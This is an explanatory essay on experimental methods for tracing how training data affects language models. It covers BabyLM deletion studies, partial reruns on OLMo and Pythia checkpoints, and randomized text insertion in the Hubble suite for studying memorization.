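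GPT-BERT, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, won both text tracks in 2024. It scored 86.1% on BLiMP in the Strict track, within 2.5 percentage points of the human score. In a statistical comparison of all the entries, Hu and colleagues found that those with a new training objective scored 4.5 points higher on average, those with a custom dataset 4.8 points higher, and those with a new architecture 3.5 points higher. Entries that used more compute also tended to score higher, while those that tried to build in linguistic biases scored 7.3 points lower on average. But these are comparisons between teams, and a team that can invent a good objective may also be better at tuning.

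Curriculum learning, in which a model sees simple text before harder text, was the most popular idea in each of the first three rounds. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it in 2023. It rarely helped, even though it resembles the way adults talk to small children.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best Strict entry on the language tasks, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4, while the organizers' baselines, versions of the previous year's GPT-BERT, reached 63.0. They no longer found a strong link between compute and score in the two text tracks. The new limit on repetition probably contributed, since successful teams in earlier rounds had used much of their extra compute for repeated passes over the training data.

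The 2026 round kept the limit and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. It also folded the tracks for images and for interaction with a teacher model into the text tracks, because those two had attracted few entries, none of which did better than text alone. Models' world knowledge, which EWoK tests, has barely improved. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest EWoK score on that year's Strict leaderboard at the time of writing, 59.54%, compared with 58.4% for the best entry in 2024 and 50% for guessing. It also reports that the official GPT-2 baseline showed a weak but statistically significant tendency to learn words in the opposite order from children, so training on a child's quantity of text evidently does not make a model learn like a child.

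### Separating direct from indirect evidence

The BabyLM corpus has probably been more useful for controlled experiments than for the competition. Suppose a model can tell that some unusual construction is grammatical. It may have seen examples of the construction, which are direct evidence, or it may have worked it out from related sentences, which are indirect evidence. Retraining can separate the two:

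1. Find every sentence that contains the construction.
2. Train a model on the full corpus and test it on new examples.
3. Delete the sentences, add other text to keep the length the same, retrain and test again. The fall in the score measures what the direct evidence contributed. Any remaining success must come from other sentences or from the model's own learning biases.
4. Delete a related construction as well. A further fall suggests that it supplied indirect evidence.
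5. Delete the same amount of random text instead, to check that the loss of text is not responsible.

A team could study the nurse question the same way, by deleting the sentences that link "nurse" with "she", measuring how much of the association survives, and then deleting suspected indirect sources such as women's first names.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) varied frequency instead, training several copies of BERT to separate how a verb's overall frequency and the relative frequency of its forms affect subject–verb agreement. BERT behaved as though it had learned the general rule but had trouble applying it when the wrong form was much more common in training than the right one. It also had trouble telling whether some forms were singular or plural.

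Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, carried out all five steps. They chose the construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. It is also rare, appearing 2,448 times in the BabyLM corpus's 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%. They refined their search until it found 17 of the 18 examples in a hand-checked sample. They trained each 12-layer model for up to 20 passes over the corpus and averaged results across three seeds for each version of the corpus.

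The test used 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each came with four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and numeral swapped and three with the article, adjective or numeral missing. The score for each version was

SLOR = (1/|C|) × log [p_model(C | preceding words) / p_unigram(C)]

where C is the phrase being tested, |C| is its length, and p_unigram is the probability it would have if every word simply occurred at its overall rate in the corpus. Dividing by p_unigram stops a version from winning because its words are common. A model got an item right only if the correct version beat all four corrupted ones.

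Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models trained without the 2,448 examples got 47%. Chance appears to be 20%, because a model that scored the five versions at random would put the correct one first that often. Misra and Mahowald give 6.25%, the odds of winning four coin tosses, which looks too low because all four comparisons involve the same correct version. The 47% is well above both figures. Simple models that use at most the three previous words got 0%, so short word sequences cannot explain the result. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got 83%.

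The search might have missed some examples, and a few could have been enough to teach the construction. To test this, the researchers added 300 examples of an ungrammatical order to the edited corpus, well above their estimate of how many they had missed. The scores hardly changed. In another control, they replaced all the real examples with the order "five beautiful a days". Those models scored 37% on the scrambled order they had seen, lower than the 47% other models scored on the real construction without having seen it. Something in the rest of the corpus must have supported the real construction.

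They looked for that support by deleting related text along with the construction and measuring the average score of the correct versions.

| Also removed | Example | Occurrences | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" or a similar word before an adjective, numeral and noun | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" before a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large fall |
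| Any amount treated as singular, including "a few plums" | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large fall |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numerals equally common after "a" or "an" | | 571,874 | Large fall |
| Random text | | 571,874 | Little |

Phrases such as "a few plums" apparently help a model learn that "a" can go with a plural amount. Removing text that treats amounts as singular made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Balancing how often adjectives and numerals follow "a" also lowered the scores of the simple models, so at least part of that effect comes from which kind of word usually follows "a". The other deletions had almost no effect on the simple models. Deleting related text mattered much less when the direct examples stayed in the corpus.

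Misra and Mahowald also split the direct examples into two sets of 1,224, one with more varied words than the other. Models generally learned the construction better from the varied set, although variety in the numerals made little difference. In total, they trained models on about twenty versions of the corpus, with three seeds for each. Few groups could afford that many training runs at the scale of Pythia's larger models.

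Their result concerns a single English construction. In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues extended the idea to many of the patterns in BLiMP, in a method called filtered corpus training. For each pattern, they removed the sentences that contained it, trained a model on the rest and measured how far its accuracy on the pattern fell. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the drops were generally small. It also compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time. The transformers predicted text better, but the LSTMs did equally well on the patterns removed from their training text. Overall prediction error was therefore a poor guide to how well a model generalized.

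*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) later found no consistent effect of removing direct evidence. In some cases models did better without it, but LSTMs became worse at the rules for contracting "want to" to "wanna". The paper suggests that direct evidence for forming questions tends to come in complicated sentences, so deleting it leaves simpler text that is easier to learn from. If so, the fall in step 3 understates what the direct evidence contributed. What counts as direct evidence also depends on the researchers' definition, and some of the sentences they left in may contain important clues.

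Deletion experiments can only test sources of indirect evidence that somebody has already thought of. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much each training example affected a prediction. These estimates could suggest which examples to delete, although retraining would still be the more direct test.

### How far a result at 100 million words reaches

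A grammar result at 100 million words may reveal little about models trained on trillions of tokens. The training data of these larger models usually contains direct evidence for even rare constructions, so what a model can learn without that evidence may not explain how they behave. BabyLM models also lack some of the abilities that people most want to explain, so they can't be used to study how training data shapes those abilities. They have little knowledge of the world, and the organizers could not get them to perform comprehension tasks from a prompt alone. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for learning from examples in a prompt developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than a Strict entry may be trained on.

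Defenders reply that if someone claims no learner could acquire a rule from a child's input without innate grammar, a single model that does so refutes the claim, whatever larger models do. Wilcox and colleagues found that BabyLM entries scored about as well on the BLiMP patterns that had featured in debates about learnability as on the rest.

This reply seems right to me only for claims that something is possible.

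If a model trained on a child-sized amount of text fails to learn something, that proves little, because a better architecture might have succeeded. A success is informative only if the model had no unfair advantage over children, and Misra and Mahowald's models made up to 20 passes through the corpus, which exposed them to about 2 billion words. Models also receive text already divided into words, unlike speech, though Wilcox and colleagues doubt that this matters much for grammar. They accept that even a success without such advantages would not prove that children learn the same way.

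For research on language models themselves, the existence proof shows that a model can judge a construction correctly without having seen examples of it. It does not establish how much of Llama 2's 83% came from examples it had seen. Measuring that would require training a second Llama 2 without those examples.

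## The case for rerunning part of a training run

Most research groups can't afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model a second time to learn what a few documents contributed. Rerunning part of the training costs a small fraction of that. A researcher takes a checkpoint from an existing run, loads it with its optimizer state, edits the training text that came next, and trains on the edited text with the original settings. The new model has the same history as the original up to the checkpoint and differs only in the text it was trained on afterwards.

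Nadkarni and colleagues set this out formally. Call the starting checkpoint Mₜ₋₁ and the next stretch of text Dₜ. Training on Dₜ produces the next checkpoint, Mₜ, and training on an edited version, D′ₜ, produces a counterfactual checkpoint, M′ₜ. For any test F, the estimated effect of the edit is

F(M′ₜ) − F(Mₜ)

Both arms share the same initial weights and the same earlier text, so much of the seed noise that affects comparisons between separately trained models cancels out. Sellam and colleagues got their clear result by comparing each of their 25 BERT models with its own treated copy.

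Continuing to train a model on new text is easier, but it usually means a new optimizer and a new learning-rate schedule, and the restart itself may change the model. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trains with a fresh schedule by default, but it checks for restart effects with one experiment that resumed OLMo 2 7B at step 925,000, near the end of its main training stage. That experiment used the saved optimizer state, the original schedule and the original stream of text, and added new documents for 100 steps.

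### The pronoun swap in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues reran part of training to test whether pronoun counts in the training data affect a model's gender bias. They took the deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the total, or about 10,000 steps). They kept the text and its order the same, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did a longer rerun of the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

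They measured bias with two benchmarks. WinoBias consists of sentences that mention two occupations, such as a mover greeting a librarian. They adapted it by asking the model whether "him" or "her" could replace one of the occupations. The score is the share of items on which the model gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability, so 1 means it always follows the stereotype and 0.5 means no bias.

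The swap lowered this score at every model size, and by more in larger models. At 6.9 billion parameters, the score fell below 0.5, so the model went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring the opposite ones.

A fall towards 0.5 is ambiguous, because the edited text has more feminine pronouns around every occupation. A model that had learned only to choose "her" every time would match the stereotype for occupations stereotyped as female but not for those stereotyped as male. If the test had equal numbers of each, the model would score 0.5, the same as a model with no associations. But a general preference for "her" would not normally take the score below 0.5 on such a test, so something else probably happened in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

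It may have been over-correction. Masculine pronouns were presumably most common around male-stereotyped occupations, so replacing them would have added the most feminine pronouns there. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes a similar problem with BERT. Further training on gender-swapped sentences alone greatly shifted the measured correlations and sometimes reversed them. The paper's main experiments mixed the swapped sentences with the originals.

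The second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, compares two versions of a sentence and measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped one. Bias also fell at every model size on this benchmark, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, hardly changed, so the swap did not reduce bias simply by damaging the model.

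Biderman and colleagues attribute both patterns to the greater capacity of large models. They suggest that larger models are less stereotyped on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, but more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs because they learn correlations more strongly. Both could be true, but an explanation that fits either result is hard to test. Biderman and colleagues also leave open whether the erratic CrowS-Pairs scores during training reflect real changes in the models or an unreliable benchmark.

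It is somewhat surprising that the swap worked so well. By the last 7% of training, the learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak, so each update was small. The deduplicated models were also on their second pass through the corpus, so they had already been trained on all of this text once with the original pronouns. The largest model in the experiment changed most, even though its peak learning rate was about an eighth of the smallest model's.

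The trend with size is based on only four models, though, with one 7% rerun each. The longer rerun at 1.4 billion parameters also does not isolate the effect of editing more text, because it started earlier in training, when the learning rate was nearly twice as high.

### What the OLMo releases provide

Most recent partial reruns use the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OLMo*, the code repository for OLMo 2, offers checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps for models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. It also gives the training data and settings for the three smaller models. Ai2 trained those three on 4 or 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then on a smaller amount of high-quality text in a stage called mid-training.

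Ai2 ran mid-training for the 1-billion-parameter model three times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and kept one of the results. Comparing the three runs gives an estimate of how much data order matters at this stage, without any new training. At 7 billion parameters, Ai2 averaged the weights of three such runs to make the final model. A researcher who edits the data and reruns one of these 7-billion-parameter runs should compare the result with the matching original run, because comparing it with the averaged model would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of averaging.

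*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran mid-training for the 1-billion-parameter model from Ai2's public checkpoint, with the optimizer state. It then put the treated model and a control through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with identical settings. The software did not restore the random-number generator's state, but this probably mattered little because the model did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

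Ai2 also released a separate set of checkpoints, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, for research on the start of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of these, saved every 1,000 steps from the untrained model to step 36,000, when the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens.

Some OLMo 2 checkpoints do not match their labels. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that the main copy of the 13-billion-parameter base model matches two other published checkpoints, one labeled as less than halfway through the first stage of training and the other as partway through mid-training. These labels cannot both be right. It also found that the main copy of the 1-billion-parameter model differs from the final checkpoint of the mid-training run that supposedly produced it. Anyone planning a rerun should first check that the starting checkpoint reproduces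 the prediction error in Ai2's training logs.

In November 2025, Ai2 released what it calls the entire "model flow" of *Olmo 3*, from training data to finished models. The release is complete enough for outsiders to repeat the training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, including mid-training, on Google's chips and software, and matched the original on held-out measures.

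Some pairs of OLMo models are not matched. According to Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the hybrid model follows the Olmo 3 7B recipe with a new architecture and learns about as much from half the data. But Ai2 also changed the learning-rate schedule and used a better data mixture, so the architecture may not account for all of the improvement.

The newest suite is Olmicro, released on November 30, 2026, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a modern version of Pythia, whose largest model scores at about chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Even the smallest Olmicro model scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions. This makes the suite more useful for studying how models learn facts, since researchers cannot suppress knowledge that a model never acquires. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, partly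 so that others can resume training or compare methods from a common starting point.

PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026) explains that Olmo 3 carries its optimizer state from one stage to the next, whereas each Olmicro stage lowers the learning rate to zero and the next begins with a new optimizer. A mid-training experiment can therefore start from the weights of any pretraining checkpoint. An experiment that starts partway through a stage still needs the optimizer state, which Ai2 also released.

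Olmicro models are pretrained on 2,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, so pretraining grows with model size, but mid-training is 100 billion tokens at every size. Mid-training therefore makes up 16% of all training for the smallest model and 2% for the largest. If an edit to the mid-training data had less effect on a larger model, the reason could be that mid-training was a smaller share of that model's training.

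### Removing and adding facts

Nadkarni and colleagues developed a general method for partial reruns and tried it on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A researcher first selects test items that show the behavior of interest, then finds the training documents that might have caused it, changes those documents, and retrains.

Most of their experiments concern facts that a model had just learned. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly, provided it kept doing so until step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger. Most such facts appear very early, with the smaller model getting at least 80% of them right by step 4,000 and the larger by step 3,000.

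Ai2's checkpoints were too far apart for this work, so the team made more. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch for its first 10,000 steps, saving it every 500 steps, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model for an extra 150 steps from its checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000. The edited stretches were therefore 500 steps (about a billion tokens) for the smaller model and 150 steps (about 630 million tokens) for the larger one, each less than 0.03% of the model's first stage of training.

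The first experiment tested whether a model learns that Paris is the capital of France because "Paris" and "France" occur in the same documents. The researchers used 12 types of relation, such as capital cities and product makers, and targeted between 62 and 367 newly learned facts in each setting. In one arm, they replaced every document that contained both names from a targeted fact, and in a more drastic arm, every document that contained either name. The replacements came from the next stretch of training and nearly always had the same number of tokens, so the surrounding text stayed in place. The researchers ran each condition five times.

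In all four settings (two stretches of training for each model), removing the documents with both names lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. The models had evidently learned much of what they needed elsewhere, perhaps from earlier text or by combining documents that each contained only one of the names.

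In all four settings, removing every document that contained either name completely suppressed learning. This edit affected 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 4.7% for the narrower edit, and in the most extreme case it replaced over half the tokens.

Such a large change might have harmed learning in general, so the researchers also tested all the facts they had not targeted, and accuracy on those barely changed. This is reassuring, but the comparison is imperfect because the targeted facts were all newly learned and probably easy to disrupt, while many of the others were either well established or still unknown. A stricter control would have used other newly learned facts whose names stayed in the text.

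The opposite edit moved documents with both names into the stretch of training before the one where the model had originally learned the fact. Accuracy rose well above the baseline in every setting but never reached 100%. Placing these documents in a given stretch makes a model more likely to learn the fact there, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Swapping pronouns again, and harder questions

Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated the pronoun swap with a design that avoids some of the ambiguity in the Pythia experiment. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model showed bias. They ran the two directions separately, making pronouns feminine for male-stereotyped occupations and masculine for female-stereotyped ones, so a document about a nurse would use "he".

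Their version of WinoBias has a model choose which of two occupations a pronoun refers to, and compares its accuracy on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. A model cannot do well on this test just by producing "her" more often. The accuracy gap narrowed for both models and in both directions, although the edits changed less than 1% of the tokens.

The smaller model began with more bias and lost more of it, whereas Biderman and colleagues found the opposite pattern with size. This is weak evidence against their pattern because the edited stretch of training differed in length and position between the two OLMo models, and the larger model had only 18 and 29 test items in the two directions, compared with 91 and 82 for the smaller.

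The last experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from two science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Many of these questions have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers found relevant documents with two retrieval methods. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and its correct answer. DPR uses trained models to turn texts into lists of numbers and looks for texts with similar lists. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents.

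The table shows average accuracy on newly learned questions over three runs, in percent. The baseline is a simple majority guess.

| Model and test | Original text | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
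| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Every edit lowered accuracy, but none brought it close to the baseline. The smallest fall, 3.8 points for DPR on MMLU with the smaller model, is not much larger than the variation between runs. The OpenBookQA figures come from about 50 questions for each model, so a single answer changes accuracy by about 2 points.

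BM25 had the larger effect in every row. It may be better at finding relevant documents, and GPT-5's assessment of a sample of the matches supports this. But the documents it chose also tended to be longer. In the MMLU experiment on the smaller model, replacing them changed 18% of the tokens, compared with 11% for DPR, even though DPR replaced slightly more documents.

The same assessment suggests why so much knowledge survived. Only 10 to 61% of the matched documents, depending on the test and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. Many of the rest covered a related topic without answering it. The searches probably also missed useful documents, so the remaining accuracy partly reflects the limits of the search.

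### Why an exact rerun gives a different model

Nadkarni and colleagues included the "original text" column because even an exact rerun gives a somewhat different model when many chips share the work. The usual explanation is that the chips may add up their partial results in a different order each time, which changes how the total is rounded. Further training can then amplify these tiny differences.

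Their results show how large the effect can be. They selected the questions in the table because the original model had just begun to answer them correctly, so by definition it scored 100% on them. Reruns on unedited text scored 78 to 90%. For the opposite experiments, they selected questions that the original model still got wrong, so it scored zero. Reruns on unedited text scored 12 to 21% on those questions.

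These figures exaggerate the noise for a typical question, because a newly learned answer is close to the border between right and wrong and the original model may have answered correctly by luck. But this kind of experiment targets questions with newly learned answers. If the researchers had compared one edited run with the published checkpoint, they could have mistaken a 10 to 22 point loss from noise alone for an effect of the edit.

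The original run therefore isn't a sufficient control, and a careful experiment also needs several reruns on the unedited text. Biderman and colleagues compared their edited Pythia models only with the originals, which leaves some doubt about the smaller differences they found. Noise was probably lower in their experiment because a low learning rate gives small differences between runs less chance to grow. Noise is also unlikely to explain why bias fell at every model size on both benchmarks.

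Repeating the rerun averages out hardware noise but not the influence of the seed, because all the repeats start from the same checkpoint. A model with a different seed might have learned the same facts earlier, or associated nurses with women more strongly, and so responded differently to the edit. Sellam and colleagues could average over 25 seeds. Ai2's three mid-training runs at 1 billion parameters do not help here, because they share a single pretraining run.

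### Late changes and lifelong changes

A partial rerun measures how a change in the text affects a model that has already learned a great deal. In the Pythia experiment, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had trained on about 279 billion tokens with ordinary pronouns before the swap to feminine pronouns began. The result does not show how the model would have turned out if it had trained on feminine pronouns from the start.

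Nadkarni and colleagues describe their edits as "highly localized" and acknowledge that this "limits the extent to which our findings apply to the full pretrained model". They attribute the restriction to limited computing power and argue that local experiments can still show how models respond to changes in their data. The same method could cover a longer stretch of training, or a whole run, if someone could pay for it.

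They also tested the edited models as soon as the edited stretch ended, with almost all of the first stage's 4 trillion tokens still to come. Later text would no doubt mention Paris and France together many more times. A fact they suppressed at step 2,000 might well have returned by step 3,000, so their experiments show that an edit can delay learning, but not that it can prevent it.

The Pythia swap does not have this problem, because it continued to the end of pretraining. It might instead overstate the effect of pronoun counts, if the last text in training has more influence than its share of the corpus would suggest. In the most direct comparison between a late change and one made throughout training, Sellam and colleagues found that swapping pronouns only at the end produced about 70% of the reduction in bias that they got from swapping them throughout. Results varied so much between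 seeds that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The figure also comes from a single measure of bias in an early model, and the result may differ for facts.

A late change to the training data is harder to interpret when it has no effect than when it has one. If swapping pronouns in the last 7% of training had changed nothing, pronoun counts might still have mattered earlier, when the learning rate was high and the association was not yet established. An effect at least shows that the finished model's behavior depended on the recent text.

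For some purposes, the effect of a late change is what matters. A developer who has already spent most of the budget on pretraining may want to know whether better data in the final stage would reduce a bias, and a partial rerun can test that. A researcher who wants to know where the bias came from needs to start from an earlier checkpoint. Repeating the pronoun swap from several earlier checkpoints, and training to the end each time, would show how quickly the effect approaches that of swapping pronouns throughout training. Each earlier start takes more compute, and starting from the beginning requires a full training run.

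## The case for many randomised insertions in one run

A partial rerun still needs at least two arms, and usually several repeats of each. Random insertion allows a comparison within a single model. A researcher collects several thousand passages, flips a coin for each, adds the chosen ones to the training text and trains once. If the finished model predicts the inserted passages better than the ones left out, the insertion must be the reason, because only chance decided which passages went in. Each passage is a small experiment that adds almost nothing to the cost, because it replaces ordinary text in a run that was already funded.

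The idea comes partly from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes what a training method produces. A number, ε, sets how much change the guarantee allows. Testing such a guarantee used to take hundreds of runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used one run and many test examples, and flipped a fair coin to decide whether to include each example. An auditor then examines the trained model and guesses which examples went in. If the guarantee holds, each guess is right with a probability of at most roughly

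e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

or 73% when ε is 1. A clearly higher success rate over many guesses shows that the guarantee is false. They proved that, for this purpose, many independent coin flips in one run are essentially as good as the same number of separate runs.

Auditors still work this way. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses the same coin flips, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends putting the test examples into the run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use. Measuring how much each insertion changed a model is more demanding than guessing which examples were inserted, because the insertions must also not affect one another.

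### How Hubble works

*Hubble* uses random insertion to study when language models memorize text that could cause trouble for their developers. The inserted text includes passages from books and Wikipedia (for copyright), biographies and chat logs (for privacy), and benchmark questions, which inflate a model's scores if it has memorized the answers. It also includes one sentence from each pair in a set of paraphrases.

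The core of the suite is eight models in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Each model has 1 or 8 billion parameters, is trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and is either standard or perturbed. The standard models train on filtered web text, and the perturbed models train on the same text in almost the same order, with the insertions added.

The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though they skipped 4 and 64 for smaller collections. They assigned fewer texts to the higher counts. For every text inserted 256 times, they inserted about 27 others less often and left out about 28. With 818,000 insertions in total, these proportions imply that they inserted roughly 45,000 different texts and left out about as many.

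To insert a text, their software picks a training sequence and splices the text in at a boundary between two documents. It then trims the sequence back to its usual length without cutting the insertion. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the chosen texts, and dropped short test questions that already appeared in the corpus. Otherwise, some texts in the zero-copy group would have been in the training data anyway.

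The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks. The researchers had expected this, since earlier work found serious damage only when repeated text made up more than 3% of a corpus.

### A causal estimate from one model

One set of insertions consists of biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and identification number. Let Yᵢ(d) be the model's score on biography i if the researchers insert it d times. The effect of d copies is the average of

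Yᵢ(d) − Yᵢ(0)

Nobody can observe the same biography's score in the same model both with d insertions and with none. Random assignment makes it possible to compare different biographies instead, because the ones left out are, on average, as easy to predict as the inserted ones would have been without insertion. The effect can therefore be estimated as the average score of the biographies inserted d times minus the average score of those inserted zero times.

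Text that repeats naturally does not allow this comparison, because a passage that occurs 256 times on the web may be a license notice or a stock phrase, which a model could predict fairly well without having seen it. *Hubble* also describes a benchmark for detecting training data that used Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as the "seen" group and later articles as the "unseen" group. A method could do well on this benchmark just by distinguishing older articles from newer ones.

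The table shows the results for the biographies in models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a random biography from the inserted group has a lower prediction error than a random one from the zero-copy group, so 0.5 means no effect.

| Copies inserted | 8B perturbed | 1B perturbed | 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
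| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

The standard model trained on none of the biographies, so its column works as a placebo. Its figures range from 0.486 to 0.519, which shows roughly how much they vary by chance. The 8-billion-parameter perturbed model shows a small effect from a single copy and a large one from 16. For the smaller model, one copy gives a figure no different from the placebo.

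The placebo is a useful check, but the estimate does not depend on it, because the perturbed model provides both the treated texts and the controls.

With only one seed, however, thousands of biographies give a precise estimate of memorization for just one model. Another seed might have produced a model that memorizes more or less.

### Corpus size, model size and timing

At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, although both trained on the same insertions the same number of times. This held for nearly all types of text. *Hubble* calls the effect dilution and recommends that developers dilute sensitive text by training on more data. Because the comparison is between two runs, random assignment does not rule out other causes. Training on the larger corpus also took about five times as many updates, so the copies were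 further apart and more training followed the last one. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered, or whether a text's share of the corpus matters more than its absolute number of copies.

The larger models memorized more at the same number of copies. The table shows this for biographies, and it held for every other task at 500 billion tokens.

To study timing, the researchers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Two received all the insertions in either the first or second half of training, and the other four received them in a single quarter. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The one that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose insertions were spread throughout. Across checkpoints, memorization rose while the insertions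 continued, peaked when they stopped and then declined. *Hubble* therefore recommends placing sensitive text early in training.

The quarters can fairly be compared with one another because the copies were equally concentrated in each, but comparing them with the ordinary model mixes the effects of timing and concentration. The learning rate also fell to a tenth of its peak over the run, so copies in the last quarter were not only more recent than those in the first but also followed by smaller updates.

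Researchers could also randomize timing within a single run by assigning each text to a random part of it. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did something close to this in *Train Once, Answer All*. They added a faint pattern of random noise to the model's internal representation of some training text, at different points in one run, and then tested whether they could detect the pattern in the trained model. Patterns added later were easier to detect, which agrees with the timing runs.

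### Why Pythia showed no effect of order

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about timing. They gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorized sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, as it would if they occurred at random at a constant rate, although the team had expected more late in training. They concluded that a developer cannot prevent memorization by moving text to the beginning or end of training.

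I think the two results differ mainly because most of the text that Pythia memorized occurs many times in the corpus. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 94% of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model memorized occur at least once in every 5 million training examples. A full Pythia run has about 146 million examples, so the model would have trained on such a sequence about 30 times or more.

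If a license notice appears 30 times in a shuffled corpus, its copies are scattered over the whole run. If the final model can reproduce the notice, all 30 positions count as memorized. Memorized positions would therefore be spread evenly over training even if the model forgot everything it had not trained on recently. The copy at step 5,000 counts as early text, although the model has trained on the same words many times since. The *Hubble* timing runs put every copy of a text in the same part of training, so an early text was absent from the rest of the run.

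On this reading, both groups measured correctly, but Biderman and colleagues' advice doesn't follow from their results. They observed where repeated text happened to fall, which is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer moved all of it. Moving a single copy of a common passage to the start of training would indeed achieve nothing.

Two other differences may contribute. One is the measure, since exact recall is coarse. In one *Hubble* model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to improve predictions of it, but exact recall improved only with 16 or more. The other is model size. Biderman and colleagues' published fit is for a model with 12 billion parameters, while all six timing runs used models with 1 billion, and a larger model may forget early text more slowly.

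### Estimating memorization from existing checkpoints

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) studied timing in Pythia without training a model or inserting data. They used difference-in-differences, a method that economists use when they cannot run an experiment. It compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period.

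Here the treated group is the text in a batch that the model trained on at step g, and the untreated group is held-out text. If Y is the average log-likelihood a checkpoint assigns to the text, the estimated memorization at a later checkpoint c is

[Y_c(batch) − Y_{g−1}(batch)] − [Y_c(held-out) − Y_{g−1}(held-out)]

Suppose the log-likelihood of the batch rises by 30 between the checkpoint before training on it and a later one, while the log-likelihood of the held-out text rises by 10. The rise of 10 reflects the model's general improvement at predicting text, so only the remaining 20 counts as memorization.

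The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, its log-likelihood would have changed by the same amount, on average, as that of the held-out text. The two may start at different levels. This assumption is plausible for Pythia because the corpus was shuffled. It could fail if, for example, the builders had removed duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text, since later training could then include near-copies of the held-out text and raise its log-likelihood. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

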